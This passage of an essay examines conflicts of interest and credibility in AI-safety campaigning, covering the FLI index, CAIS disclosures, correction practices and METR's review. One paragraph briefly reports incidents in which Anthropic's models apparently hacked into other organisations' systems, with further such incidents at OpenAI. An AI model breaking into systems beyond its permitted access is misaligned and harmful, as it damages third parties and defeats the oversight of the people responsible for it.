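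FLI could separate the index from its campaigns more easily than it could split into two organisations. It could hand the index to a university or another non-profit and fund it several years in advance, so that FLI could not cut the budget over a grade it disliked.

FLI publishes its accounts and larger grants, so outsiders can compare its spending on advertising with its spending on research. Disclosure lets readers look for a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show whether the conflict had any effect. It also makes a group's connections easier to report, as when VentureBeat linked CAIS, through its main donor, to the controversial effective altruism movement. Hiding the donor would have looked worse once a reporter found out. A joint statement should at least disclose who organised it, who paid for it, and any work its leaders do for a company it criticises or for that company's competitors.

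Abramovitch and Chen corrected their comparison of YouTube channels in public, and readers of the comments could see which numbers had changed and why. People who had already repeated the first ranking may never have seen the corrections. A campaign could address this by keeping a dated list of corrections on its website and sending important ones to everyone who received the original, including reporters. CAIS could start with the discrepancy between "joined" and "led".

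A warning can spread widely even when the person giving it admits uncertainty. Coxon's did, although he told NPR that researchers don't know how to control AI systems safely or whether they will solve the problem in time. But he had also written that the companies were "gambling with our lives", which fits a headline better, and reporters tend to leave caveats out. Environmental scientists have the same difficulty getting attention for careful results. It helps to put the doubt in the same sentence as the claim, as in "some researchers think this could kill everyone, and most experts in one survey thought it unlikely", because an editor then has to cut both or neither.

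Anthropic asked the testing organisation METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked into other organisations' systems. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) attacked the choice because METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate and colleague of Amodei's, and because METR's chief executive had ties to effective altruism at university. The article is partisan and doesn't identify any finding that METR changed to please Anthropic. Independent researchers have also embarrassed AI companies. WYSO reports that they found further incidents at OpenAI. They say the company knew about these and kept quiet.

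But The Blaze's readers are among the people a broad campaign wants to reach, and a reviewer they have already dismissed won't reassure them. The field is small enough that nearly everyone qualified to check a technical claim has worked or lived with somebody on the other side. An organisation could add a reviewer who has a record of disagreeing with it and let that person publish a short comment beside the work. Such reviewers may be easier to recruit than campaigners might expect, since Verdon and Soares both signed the MisAnthropic Statement. CAIS or FLI could ask one of the accelerationists who signed it to read their next public summary before release.
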